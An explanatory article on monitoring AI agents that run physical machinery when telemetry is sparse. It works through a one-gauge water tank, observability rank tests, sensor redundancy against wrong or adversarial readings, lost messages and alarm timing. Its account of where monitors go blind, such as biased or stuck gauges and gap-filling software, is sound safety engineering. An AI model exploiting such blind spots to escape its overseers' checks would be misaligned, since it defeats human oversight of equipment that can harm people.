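# Monitoring AI agents that run machinery when sensor data are sparse or unreliable

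## What does it mean to monitor an AI agent that runs machinery?

An AI agent that runs machinery is software built on a learned model that chooses and carries out actions on physical equipment. Such agents now set valves in chemical plants, switch pumps at waterworks and adjust the cooling of data centres. Monitoring one means judging from measurements whether the machine is still safe, and raising an alarm or intervening when it isn't. The monitor may be a simple device, a program or a person at a screen.

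Telemetry is the set of measurements that a machine sends to its supervisor. A large plant may send thousands of measurements, while a pumping station at the end of a bad radio link may send only one, which may be late or wrong. Telemetry is sparse when it has too few sensors, too few readings, long delays, gaps or much noise. The danger is that an agent takes a machine towards an accident while the few available readings look normal. In control theory, observability is the property that lets someone work out a system's internal state from its measurements over time. Even a machine with a great deal of telemetry can lack observability for the parts of its state that matter most.

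### The control loop

Automatic machinery works in a loop. A sensor measures something in the process, such as the water level in a tank. A controller compares the reading with a target and works out a command. An actuator, such as a pump, valve, fan or motor, carries out the command, the process responds, and the sensor measures the result. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes autonomous machines similarly, but counts communications as a separate part. This is the right approach for a remote site, because the link between sensor and controller can fail while both still work.

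Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that measure and control physical processes. The controller in an OT system is commonly a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) formula, which sets its output from the size of the error, the error accumulated so far and how fast the error is changing. An engineer can read this formula and predict its behaviour, but a learned controller is much harder to read. Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward, often in a simulator. The National Academies warn that such controllers can be highly effective and still behave unstably enough to cause crashes.

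An AI agent can enter the control loop at two points. It can replace the controller and command the actuator itself, or it can change the target (the "setpoint") and leave a conventional controller to move the equipment. In the second arrangement, the conventional controller's limits usually stay in force, which helps, but a bad setpoint within those limits can still do damage. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* describes the full loop at a South Korean state water company. Sensors from the water source to the consumer send quantity and quality readings to the plant's supervisory computer. AI trained on three years of data then calculates control values and operates equipment, including switching pumps on and off.

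The monitor runs alongside this loop. It receives telemetry and can sound an alarm, block a command or switch the machine from the agent to a fallback, which is a simpler controller or a shutdown. The source of the monitor's telemetry matters as much as its response, because if the monitor and the agent read the same gauge and it fails, both get bad data.

### Commands, state and surroundings

Commands are the easiest thing to watch because they exist as numbers in a computer before anything moves. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) built an AI controller for the chilled-water valves that cool hotels. Every command passes through fixed rules that learning cannot loosen. One rule limits a valve to a change of 10 percentage points per five-minute cycle, measured from the last command executed, regardless of its source. Opening a closed valve fully therefore takes at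 least ten cycles, which gives a person time to notice.

An agent's commands don't show what the machinery did or whether it is safe. A pump that is ordered to stop may keep running because a contact has welded shut, and an order to run at half speed is harmless when a tank is half empty but dangerous when it is full. An unusual command isn't necessarily unsafe either. *"A world's first" is now routine*, by the Japanese control-systems maker Yokogawa, describes the first 35 days in which the company's AI ran a column in a chemical plant. Operators telephoned a manager several times to ask whether they could switch the AI off, because it was using the valves in ways they had never thought of. According to the company, the AI controlled the column well throughout. The operators could see that the commands were unusual, but they needed other information to judge whether they were unsafe.

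Monitoring an AI agent that runs machinery means tracking the machine's state, such as the level in a tank, the pressure in a vessel, or the position of an arm. Usually one quantity, the safety-relevant output, determines whether harm follows. A monitor with a direct reading of it does not need a theory about the agent's intentions. Many machines have no sensor on that quantity, or have one in the wrong place.

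The surroundings, such as rain upstream, demand for water or a person walking into a robot's path, can make a safe state dangerous before any sensor on the machine registers a change. They also determine whether the agent is working in conditions like those of its training. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) shows the AI at the Korean waterworks sorting raw water into clusters such as normal, high turbidity, heavy rainfall and excessive algae, with a separate model for each. A monitor might do something similar and block an agent from running in conditions it wasn't built for. But the National Academies point out that if the detector of unfamiliar conditions is itself a learned component, it will make errors too.

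### A tank with one gauge

A small example makes the consequences of poor telemetry easy to calculate. A water tank stands at a remote site with nobody on it. A pump fills the tank, consumers draw from it, and an AI agent sets the pump. The tank has an area of 50 square metres, an alarm level of 8 metres and an overflow at 10 metres. The greatest net inflow is 0.1 cubic metres per second, so the fastest possible rise is

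0.1 ÷ 50 = 0.002 metres per second, or 0.12 metres per minute.

At that rate the water takes just under 17 minutes to rise from the alarm level to the overflow. The only sensor is a level gauge that sends a reading every 5 minutes, with a standard error of 0.05 metres. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of readings fall within that distance of the true level. Real waterworks tend to measure more. Shin lists plant inflow and outflow among the AI's inputs, alongside the level of the clearwell, the tank that holds treated water. This example deliberately uses less data and considers only one harm, overflow.

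Telemetry can fall short in several ways, and they do different damage.

| Form of sparse telemetry | What reaches the monitor | Effect in the example tank |
|---|---|---|
| Absent sensor | Nothing, ever, about one quantity | No flow meter, so any figure for the inflow has to come from changes in level |
| Slow sampling | Good values, far apart | The level can rise 0.6 m between readings |
| Delay | Good values, out of date | A reading that arrives 4 minutes late can be 0.48 m too low |
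| Lost messages | Gaps | Two losses in a row leave 15 minutes between readings, time for a rise of 1.8 m |
| Noise | Values scattered around the truth | Typical error of 0.05 m on each reading |
| Constant bias | Values all wrong by the same amount | A gauge that reads 0.5 m low sets off the alarm at a true level of 8.5 m |
| Stuck reading | An old value, repeated as if new | A gauge frozen at 6 m still shows 6 m as the tank overflows |

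Lost messages are fairly easy to detect. If every reading carries the time of measurement, a supervisor can see that data are missing or old and can act on that alone. Biased and stuck readings are worse because they arrive on schedule and look like good data. A frozen gauge on a filling tank looks the same as a working gauge on a tank whose level is constant, except that its readings may be too steady. An instrument with 5 centimetres of scatter should not return the same figure ten times in a row.

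Noise and bias also call for opposite remedies. Averaging many readings reduces noise but leaves bias unchanged. Subtracting one reading from the next removes a constant bias from the estimated rate of rise but increases the noise. In the tank, the errors of two successive readings, if independent, combine to about 0.07 metres. Over 5 minutes and 50 square metres, this makes the estimated net inflow uncertain by roughly 0.012 cubic metres per second, or 12% of the greatest net inflow. Lacking a flow meter therefore reduces accuracy only modestly while the gauge works, but if the gauge sticks, the estimated net inflow is zero whatever the true value.

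Delay can come from the physical system as well as the communications link. In liquid-cooled data centres, the coolant takes time to warm up. Phaidra (2026), a company that sells AI control for such sites, says this delays temperature-based control by three to five minutes. Its agent uses the electrical power drawn by the computer racks as an earlier signal, which the company says cuts the effective response delay to under 10 seconds. These are a vendor's figures, but the physical reasoning is sound. It also applies to monitors, which can detect a change minutes earlier by measuring its cause than by sampling its effect more often.

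Software often hides gaps before anyone sees them. In the hotel system, Ali and colleagues keep a memory of each sensor's value for every five-minute slot of the day. Each genuine reading updates the memory by the rule

new memory = α × reading + (1 − α) × old memory, with α = 2 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.5,

so that today's reading counts for half and earlier days for the rest. When a sensor drops out, the program fills the gap from this memory. That is a sensible way to keep a forecast of room temperature going. For a monitor it would be treacherous, since the filled-in value describes a typical day at that hour and contains nothing about today. A monitor on the tank would go on receiving Tuesday's usual level while the water ran over the rim. Any monitor that shares data with such a program needs to know which values are measurements and which are guesses.

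The same system also has safeguards against corrupt readings. It clips temperatures to a plausible physical range and caps how far any one bad cycle can shift the forecasting model's parameters. Neither safeguard detects a sensor frozen at a believable value. The cap limits how much that reading can change the model in each cycle, but the valve controller still receives the reading, and the limit on valve movement contains the resulting error.

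### What AI agents control today

The chemical industry has some of the clearest cases of direct control. At the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials in Japan, Yokogawa's reinforcement-learning agent sets two valves on a distillation column that makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Staff had operated those valves by hand because conventional automation could not cope with changes in the weather. The agent first learned on a simulator, then made suggestions that operators entered themselves. It then controlled the valves on its own for 35 days in early 2022 and became a routine part of operations that April. The agent keeps the liquid level in the column within 5% of its target. If something goes wrong, staff can stop the agent and return to the ordinary control system, and the plant also has safety instrumentation. The agent is relatively easy to monitor because a sensor measures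 the quantity it controls, staff are nearby, and the old controls still work.

In October 2025 Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated agents directly control the removal of acid gas. Engineers introduced the agents in three phases and connected them to the existing control system to use its safety functions. The company reports that the plant uses 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gas) and that operators intervene manually far less often. It did not disclose in the announcement which measurements the agents receive or who can override them. Less manual intervention is good for efficiency, but it also gives operators less practice at taking over.

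K-water's plant at Hwaseong is the closest real example to the tank described here. Its AI runs all eight treatment processes, from intake to ozone dosing, and according to Shin it recalculates every one to five minutes. It adjusts inlet valves, coagulant and chlorine doses, and equipment schedules, using inputs that include flows, turbidity, residual chlorine and the clearwell level. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from an infrastructure certification scheme, reports that the system adjusts to sudden changes in water quality without manual intervention. The plant is still staffed. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *A1-HRD 17th Meeting* (2025) records a visit to the plant, which then had 25 employees working two shifts in teams of four, with minimal human involvement in chemical dosing. Staff can walk to a tank and look into it, which gives the plant a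 source of information that an unstaffed site lacks.

DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes how Google began in 2016 with a system that recommended cooling settings for staff to apply, and later let the AI control the cooling directly. Zhan et al. (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran experiments totalling 2,000 hours in a working data centre and saved 14% to 21% of the cooling energy with no violation of safety or operating limits. That is a good record, but it covers only the limits that sensors measured.

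Firms differ in what they let the agent change. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a system aimed at the airflow setpoint, while the permitted range of temperature and humidity stays fixed. Equinix's *The Sustainability Stack* (2026) reports small airflow adjustments within guardrails at several sites. Phaidra's agent sends setpoints to the units that distribute coolant. The best available description of who can intervene in Phaidra's system is second-hand. Sacra, an investment research firm, writes that operators can override the system manually and that it returns to the original controls if the network fails or sensors drift. Drift, a slowly growing bias, is harder to detect than a network failure because detecting it requires something to compare the sensor with.

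The hotel controller has so far only given advice. Ali and colleagues run it in "shadow" on 104 cooling units, where it logs a recommended valve position every five minutes while the existing building system stays in control. They say this establishes nothing yet about comfort or energy use in a real building. However, the design already allows the controller to take over a unit. An operator can promote a unit, or the software can do so after at least five hours with a predicted violation rate below 0.40, and it demotes the unit again if the measured rate reaches 0.60. A separate register must also list the unit as live before any command goes through. Such loose thresholds may be acceptable for the temperature of a hotel room, but not for a tank that must never overflow.

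In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to plan two drives for the Perseverance rover on Mars, of 210 and 246 metres. Claude worked from orbital images and slope data to produce waypoints, the fixed points at which the rover takes up new instructions. NASA says the team then ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending anything. These values were simulated, so this was a very thorough check of the commands before the rover moved.

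Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* illustrates two limits on monitoring. Claude proposed a route, which people checked, amended and sent to the rover. The rover's drivers changed the route near a narrow corridor because ground-level photographs, which Claude had not received, gave them a clearer view of the sand ripples beside it. A signal also takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth could have stopped the rover in time if it had started to slip. During the drive, only onboard systems could act quickly to protect it, including AutoNav, which steers around obstacles between waypoints.

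The agent with the least telemetry is a security agent. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained a defender for a small industrial network with three supervisory computers and two water tanks, each with its own controller. Every 30 seconds the defender receives six packet counts: one for traffic between the network's segments, one for each supervisory computer and one for each tank controller. It uses these counts to estimate how far an intruder has got. It can then do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank process or reset everything, without human approval. The work used an emulated network built from software containers, not a live plant.

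The defender infers the state of the network well. Its best version keeps 500 running guesses about that state, and its total penalty came close to that of a defender that could see the intruder's every move. The penalty it was trained to minimise is more troubling, because it leaves out the water level, which is also missing from the six counts. A tank process under an attacker's control adds 10 points per period and resetting it adds 3, so a reset lowers the expected total by the next period once the estimated chance of tampering passes about 30%. The reset adds the same 3 points whether the tank is half empty or a few centimetres from the brim. Le and Stadler acknowledge that the work does not yet consider operational safety, and they plan to add safety constraints when they move to an industrial testbed.

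## When can a few measurements reveal a dangerous state?

A monitor can sometimes calculate the quantity that matters from other measurements when no sensor measures it directly. Control theory has a test for when this is possible. The test gives a definite answer for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes and add together. The example tank is close to linear.

### The rank test

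Engineers describe a machine by its state, the list of numbers that determines, together with future commands, what happens next. For a linear system with readings at regular intervals,

next state = Ax + Bu, measurement = Cx,

where x is the state and u is the command. A, B and C are fixed tables of numbers (matrices). A describes how the state evolves on its own, B how commands change it, and C what the sensors measure. The system is observable if the measurements and commands over some period are consistent with only one starting state.

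The control theorist Rudolf Kalman devised a test for whether a series of readings determines the starting state, x. Let the matrix A describe how the state changes at each step, and C how the sensors measure it. The first reading equals Cx, the next equals CAx plus a known contribution from the command, the one after that equals CA²x plus another known contribution, and so on, so each reading gives an equation about x. The test stacks the rows of C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of quantities in the state. The rank of this stack is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. If the rank is n, the equations have one solution. If it is lower, some different states produce identical readings, and no algorithm can tell them apart. Waiting for more readings doesn't help, because the rows from CAⁿ onward are combinations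 of the earlier ones.

Let the tank's state be its level and its outflow, with the outflow unknown but constant. Assume for now that the pump's setting determines its flow exactly. A net inflow of 1 cubic metre per second for 5 minutes would raise the water by 300 ÷ 50 = 6 metres, so

next level = level + 6 × (pump flow − outflow),
next outflow = outflow.

A has the rows (1, −6) and (0, 1). With the level gauge as the only sensor, C is (1, 0) and CA is (1, −6). Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2, and the gauge alone is enough to find both the level and the outflow. For example, if the level rises from 5.00 to 5.12 metres while the pump delivers 0.08 cubic metres per second, the net inflow is 0.12 ÷ 6 = 0.02 cubic metres per second and the outflow is 0.06.

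If a flow meter on the outlet replaces the gauge, C becomes (0, 1) and CA is also (0, 1), so the rank is 1. Both rows multiply the level by zero. An operator can therefore use the flow meter and the pump's settings to calculate how far the water has fallen since noon, but not the level at noon.

### A gauge cannot expose its own bias

If the gauge reads wrong by a constant amount, this bias becomes a third unknown in the state, and each reading is the level plus the bias. The stack now has the rows (1, 0, 1), (1, −6, 1) and (1, −12, 1). The columns for level and bias are identical, so the rank stays at 2 although there are three unknowns. A level of 8.5 metres on a gauge that reads 0.5 metres low gives the same readings as a level of 8 metres on a perfect gauge. The readings still determine the outflow, because it depends only on the differences between them.

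*Model-plant mismatch learning offset-free model predictive control* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives the general condition under which an observable system stays observable when unknown constants are added. It implies that a monitor can estimate no more unknown constants than it has measured outputs. The tank has one measured output, so a monitor cannot estimate both the outflow and the bias.

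Knowing the outflow exactly would not solve the problem. *Offset-Free Data-Driven Predictive Control* (Heinze Faro, Nie and Trodden, 2026) explains that a constant offset in the output is indistinguishable from a plant's own integrating behaviour. A tank integrates because it accumulates the difference between inflow and outflow. When the two balance, it stays at whatever level it has reached. It behaves the same at 8.5 metres as at 8, so the readings cannot reveal the true level.

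A longer record doesn't help either. *Analysis increments for model bias diagnosis and correction* (2026) proves a similar limit for errors in forecasting models. If every true state is shifted by a constant that the sensors cannot register, a model with a suitable bias reproduces the shifted history perfectly. Only prior knowledge of the starting state can favor one version over the other, and that evidence does not get stronger as the record gets longer. Years of data therefore may not help a learned monitor notice what a simple calculation misses.

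The remedy is an independent measurement. A second gauge known to be unbiased raises the rank to 3. If the second gauge may also be biased, there are four unknowns and the rank is still 3, so the monitor can find the difference between the two biases but not either bias alone. A cheaper option is a float switch at a surveyed height of 8 metres. When a working switch trips, the water is at 8 metres, whatever the gauge reads. A visit with a measuring rod gives the same kind of information, but only for that day.

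### Noise and the size of a leak

The rank test assumes perfect readings. In the tank, noise makes the difference between two readings uncertain by about 0.07 metres, or 3.5 cubic metres of water. Dividing by the time between the readings gives the uncertainty in the outflow:

A volume of 3.5 m³ spread over the interval between readings equals an average flow of about 12 litres per second when readings are 5 minutes (300 s) apart, and about 1 litre per second when they are an hour (3,600 s) apart.

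The rank is 2 in both cases, but the two estimates are useful for different purposes. Fitting a straight line through all 13 readings in the hour reduces the error further, to about 0.6 litres per second.

Suppose a monitor is given the normal outflow and raises an alarm when its estimate of the outflow differs from normal by three standard errors. If it compares only two readings, a leak of any rate reaches that threshold once it has lowered the water by about 0.21 metres, a loss of 10.6 cubic metres. The table gives the time each leak takes to reach the threshold, rounded up to the next reading for the larger leaks.

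| Leak | Comparing two readings | Fitting a line through all readings |
|---|---|---|
| 50 litres per second | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 10 litres per second | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 1 litre per second | 3 hours | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| 0.1 litres per second | About 30 hours | About 7.5 hours |

The times for small leaks are optimistic because they assume constant demand. Consumers change their use by far more than 1 litre per second over a few hours, and a leak and a busy morning have the same effect on the gauge. Small leaks therefore show up late, and probably only when demand is low, such as at night. The same arithmetic applies to a pump that delivers more than its setting implies, which could make the tank overflow. Whether an alarm leaves enough time to act also depends on how fast the water is rising.

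A yes-or-no test can also pass a system whose state cannot be estimated usefully in practice, which is why *Observability, Identifiability and Sensitivity of Vision-Aided Navigation* (2013) calls rank conditions "fragile". Suppose the tank seeps 0.1% of its contents every 5 minutes. Seepage depends on the true level, so if the monitor knows all the other flows, the gauge's bias now passes the rank test. But a bias of half a metre changes the expected fall between readings by only half a millimetre, a hundredth of the gauge's scatter. An error of 0.1 litres per second in the assumed demand would hide that difference completely. A designer should therefore treat the rank test as a preliminary check and ask how large the error in each estimate will be after a given time.

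### Observing only what matters for safety

A monitor that guards against overflow doesn't need the whole state. *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (Montanari, Duan and colleagues, 2022) studies when a chosen part of the state can be recovered even if the rest can't. The chosen quantity is z = Fx, where F is a row of numbers that picks it out. The system is functionally observable if adding F to the stack of rows from the rank test leaves the rank unchanged, which means that F is a combination of rows the sensors already supply.

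The tank shows why this is useful. If the pump may not deliver exactly what its setting implies, the pump's error must be added to the state, which then has three unknowns. A worn pump and a rise in demand affect the level in the same way, so the level gauge cannot separate them, and the rank is only 2. However, the level and the net inflow both pass the functional test, and together they determine when the tank will overflow. A monitor can therefore predict overflow without determining whether the pump is worn, although the maintenance team may want to find out.

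With a biased gauge, the outflow passes the functional test but the level fails it. The monitor can calculate how fast the water is rising but not how close it is to the rim. Two of the three quantities are recoverable in both examples, yet only one of the tanks is safe to monitor, so the number of recoverable quantities matters less than whether they include the safety-relevant output.

Montanari and colleagues also give a rule that needs only a diagram of the system, with an arrow from each variable to every variable it affects. A target is recoverable, for almost all values of the physical constants, if a chain of arrows leads from it to a sensor and it isn't part of a certain kind of bottleneck, where several variables act through too few others. In one example with ten variables and two sensors, the full system is unobservable because one variable has no path to a sensor, but the target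 has a path and is recoverable. In a similar system that is fully observable, an estimator for the target alone has to track two quantities, instead of the eight needed to estimate the whole unmeasured state.

In the tank, outflow affects level, so an arrow leads from the outflow to the gauge. Level does not affect outflow in this model, so no arrow leads from the level to a flow meter. The same check shows that Le and Stadler's network defender cannot recover the water level from packet counts unless the level affects network traffic. However, the rule assumes that each sensor measures a single variable. A biased gauge measures the sum of two, so the diagram alone would not reveal the bias problem.

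Demand does not have to be constant either. *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability* (2026) develops tests for whether a chosen quantity can be recovered in a linear system with unknown inputs. For the tank, the unknown input would be consumers' demand, and a working level gauge easily satisfies the tests because it measures the level directly. The tests are more useful when a monitor has to infer the safety-relevant quantity from measurements elsewhere in the plant.

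### How many gauges does a wrong reading require?

A constant bias is a mild fault because its form is known. Other faulty sensors may drift, jump, freeze or return arbitrary numbers. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved that recovering the full state with up to q arbitrarily wrong sensors requires the system to remain observable after any 2q sensors are removed. The requirement is 2q rather than q because the wrong sensors are not identified in advance.

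If two gauges measure the same water level and one reads 6 metres and the other 9, either could be faulty, and the readings don't show which. If a third gauge also reads 9 metres, a level of 6 would require two faults, so the level must be 9 if at most one gauge is wrong. Three gauges meet the condition because removing any two leaves one, from which the level is still observable.

The general argument has the same form. If removing some 2q sensors leaves the system unobservable, two different states produce identical readings on the remaining sensors. The removed sensors can be divided into two groups of q. With at most q faults, the complete set of readings could then come from one state with faults in one group, or from the other state with faults in the other group.

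Detecting a sensor fault takes fewer sensors than correcting it. Lee, Shim and Eun (2018) showed in *On Redundant Observability* that a monitor can detect q wrong sensors if the system stays observable after any q sensors are removed.

| Level gauges | One gauge sends nothing | One gauge is arbitrarily wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No level | The monitor cannot detect the fault |
| 2 | The other gauge still gives the level | The monitor detects a disagreement but cannot say which gauge is wrong |
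| 3 | Two gauges still give the level | The two that agree give the level |

Noise weakens these guarantees because small faults can't be distinguished from scatter in the readings. Lee and colleagues show that if the noise is bounded, the resulting error in the estimate is too. Comparing two of the tank's gauges once reliably reveals only disagreements larger than about 0.2 metres. Averaging an hour of comparisons lowers that threshold to about 0.06 metres if the fault is constant.

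Different kinds of sensor are not always interchangeable in this count. Two level gauges and a flow meter make three sensors, but removing both gauges leaves only the flow meter, which is not enough to recover the level, so the system fails the condition for correcting one arbitrary fault. The flow meter still helps with simpler faults. If one gauge has frozen while the pump setting and the flow meter imply that the level is rising, the monitor can identify which gauge to ignore.

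In large plants, it is hard to decide where to put spare sensors. *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026) describes how to tolerate the loss of any q sensors by identifying each part of the system that needs a measurement and measuring q + 1 different variables there, each with a separate sensor. The network that carries the readings also needs spare links. This protects against sensors that drop out, but correcting wrong readings takes more redundancy. These calculations do not account for common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several parts that were assumed to be independent. For example, three gauges that share a power supply may meet the condition for q = 1 but all fail together.

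*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) applies the condition to runtime assurance, a design in which a monitor switches from an unverified controller to a verified fallback. According to the paper, when readings are noise-free, a monitor that intervenes only when necessary can guarantee safety despite q wrong channels if and only if the safety-relevant output stays observable after any 2q channels are removed.

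A monitor needs fewer sensors if it is allowed to intervene unnecessarily. If overflow is the only danger, two gauges are enough to tolerate one arbitrary fault, because the monitor can stop the pump whenever either gauge reads above 8 metres. The working gauge ensures that the pump stops, provided readings arrive often enough. However, a gauge stuck at 9 metres keeps the pump off until somebody repairs the gauge, and consumers may run out of water. If an empty tank is also dangerous, for example because firefighters depend on the water, stopping the pump is not always safe and a third gauge becomes much more valuable.

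### How many lost readings are too many?

In the tank, uncertainty about the level grows by addition. Each missed reading allows at most another 0.6 metres of rise. In other machines it multiplies. A chemical reactor may produce heat that speeds up its own reaction, and a balancing robot falls faster the further it leans. For one variable that multiplies by a factor a between readings, with a greater than 1, Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, found the share of readings that has to arrive. They studied a Kalman filter, which predicts the state from a model and corrects the prediction whenever a reading comes in. The average squared error of its estimate stays bounded only if each reading arrives with a probability above

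1 − 1/a².

A lost reading multiplies the squared error by a² and adds some new uncertainty. A reading that arrives cuts the error back to a limited size, however large it was before. If readings arrive with probability p, the surviving error changes on average by a factor of (1 − p)a² per step, and it stays finite only if that factor is below 1. The arrival rate must therefore exceed 0.31 for a = 1.2 and 0.75 for a = 2. In a simulation with a = 1.25, where the threshold is 0.36, Sinopoli and colleagues found that a small increase in the arrival rate across the threshold cut the estimation error by about three orders of magnitude.

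The factor a depends on the sampling interval as well as the machine. A disturbance that doubles every 5 minutes has a = 2 for readings 5 minutes apart. With readings every 2.5 minutes, a falls to 1.41 and the critical rate falls to 0.5. For the tank, a is 1, so the critical rate is zero and any steady rate of readings above zero keeps the average error finite. This is a very weak assurance, because a finite error can still exceed the 2 metres between the alarm level and the rim.

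Even when the arrival rate is well above the critical rate, the result limits only an average of the error. Suppose a = 2, a reading is sent every 5 minutes, and 80% of readings arrive. A run of at least five losses will begin about once a fortnight, and five losses multiply an existing error by 32. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) points out that the critical rate also depends on whether the designer wants to limit the expected size of the error or its expected square. For a = 2, the reasoning above gives 0.5 for the size and 0.75 for the square. A safety engineer usually wants a guarantee that the error will never exceed a fixed limit, but if losses are random and independent, no arrival rate below 100% provides one.

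The formula extends to many larger systems if a is taken from the fastest-growing component. Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, prove this and identify exceptions. In one exception, two components double at each step, one of them also changes sign, and a sensor measures only their sum. Even-numbered readings all contain one combination of the two starting values and odd-numbered readings contain another, so the monitor needs readings of both kinds. Mo and Sinopoli's formula gives a critical rate of 0.94 for this system instead of 0.75. Machines that oscillate can have the same problem if the readings fall at points in the cycle that repeat the same information.

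Sinopoli and colleagues also assume that losses are independent of one another and of the machine's state, and they leave correlated losses to later work. This assumption is doubtful at a remote site, where a storm can take down the radio link for an hour while it fills the tank. Readings are then most likely to go missing when they are most needed.

### Nonlinear plants, poor models and cameras

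Many machines are nonlinear, which sometimes makes their state easier to determine. In *Observability analysis and state estimation of lithium-ion batteries*, Zhao, Duncan and Howey (2015) estimated the charge in a battery whose voltage sensor had an unknown constant bias. If voltage rose in a straight line with charge, as it does in a capacitor, their model would be unobservable, for much the same reason as in the tank. But a real battery's voltage follows a curve, and the slope at each point gives information about the charge that doesn't depend on the bias. In tests on a small lithium-ion cell, the standard filter, which replaces the curve with a straight line at each step, could fail to track the charge. A filter that kept more of the curve's shape was much more accurate.

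A tank with sloping walls would have the same advantage. A known inflow raises the water more slowly where the tank is wider, so the rate of rise gives information about the true level. This works only if the inflow is known and the pump is running. Zhao and colleagues note that two states of a nonlinear system may be distinguishable under some inputs and not under others. This is a problem when an AI agent chooses the inputs, because an agent that learns to hold a machine very steady, which operators generally like, may also remove the variation that a monitor could have used to detect a faulty sensor.

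Nonlinear results also tend to be local. They show that a monitor can distinguish a state from its close neighbours, but a distant state might still produce the same readings. *On Functional Observability of Nonlinear Systems and the Design of Functional Observers* (2025) extends functional observability to nonlinear systems in this local sense. It covers systems without external inputs, whereas a machine controlled by an agent receives them constantly.

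All of these tests apply to a model, which may be wrong. If the tank's pump delivers 10% less than its setting implies, a monitor that calculates outflow from the setting will overestimate it by the shortfall, and its stated margin of error will not include the mistake. Fitting a model to data is also a problem because rank can depend on two numbers being exactly equal, and fitted numbers never are. Al-Eryani reports that a model error of a fraction of a per cent changed the calculated number of tolerable wrong channels by a factor of three, while a continuous measure of the safety margin changed by only 1%. A claim that a system tolerates two faulty sensors therefore means little without the safety margin.

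Sometimes the readings can show only how likely a dangerous state is. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) uses the example of a simplified car that may be on a dry road, on ice or off the road. Its sensor gives the same reading for ice and off-road ground. After one dry reading and two icy ones, the probability that the car is off the road is 13/22, or 59%. A monitor with a threshold of 25% should raise an alarm, even though the alarm will often be false. Checking that a monitor raises the correct alarm for every possible sequence of readings is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. The paper's prototype still produced monitors that are provably correct on as many as 10²² sequences. The proof depends on the model's probabilities being right.

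The rank test is least applicable to cameras, because images don't directly measure distance or speed and no simple matrix C connects the state to the pixels. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate safety margins from images and then apply conformal prediction. They compare the network's estimates with the true margins in separate calibration runs, then subtract enough from later estimates to keep them from exceeding the true margins in a chosen share of cases, such as 95%. The monitors achieved the target coverage on real driving data from Waymo, the self-driving car company.

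That guarantee requires new runs to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning roughly that they come from the same mixture of conditions. A camera pointed at the tank's wall might estimate the water level well through a year of ordinary weather, but the guarantee would no longer hold in the first thick fog. Adding motion sensors doesn't necessarily restore observability. *Observability, Identifiability and Sensitivity of Vision-Aided Navigation* shows that navigation by camera and motion sensors is unobservable if the motion sensors' biases can drift in unknown ways. It also calculates a limit on how far apart two paths can be while still fitting the same data. With sufficiently varied movement and slow drift, that distance can be small enough for the estimate to be useful.

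## How often must data arrive for an alarm to come in time?

An alarm has to come early enough for a person or a program to act on it. Engineers call the time available the process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, follows the standard IEC 61508 and defines it as the time from a failure in the process or its controls to the hazardous event if the safety function does not act.

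An alarm can rarely use all of that time. If the example tank's pump sticks at full power when the water stands at 5 metres, the tank can overflow after about 42 minutes. The water takes the first 25 minutes to reach the alarm level of 8 metres, so only the 16.7 minutes from there to the rim are usable. Ed Marszal, a member of the committee for the process industry's safety standard, IEC 61511, makes the same point about a chemical reactor in a 2025 podcast from his consultancy, Kenexis. When a coolant pump fails, the coolant keeps flowing briefly, the reactor then warms through its normal range, and the heat has to pass through the metal sleeve around the thermometer before the safety equipment can respond. Marszal says the committee plans to base its response-time rule on the shorter period that remains after such delays, although the set of standards that IEC (2026) published in February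 still contains the 2016 edition of IEC 61511.

### The time budget

In those 16.7 minutes the monitor has to receive a reading above 8 metres, confirm it, decide what to do and stop the pump. If it needs n readings at intervals of T minutes,

worst-case response = n × T + transmission + decision + action.

The first wait can last a full interval because the water may pass 8 metres just after a reading. Suppose that readings come every 5 minutes, the monitor needs two of them, the decision takes 3 minutes, stopping the pump takes 1 and transmission is instant. The worst case is then

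5 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 14 minutes,

which leaves 2.7 minutes to spare. One lost message makes it 19 minutes, and the tank overflows. With readings every 10 minutes, the worst case is 24 minutes even if nothing is lost.

A trial run could easily miss both problems. If the water passes 8 metres at a random moment between readings, one lost message leads to an overflow in about 47% of the fastest fills, and taking readings every 10 minutes leads to an overflow in about 73%. An engineer who tests 10-minute readings with a single fill therefore has roughly a one in four chance of seeing no overflow.

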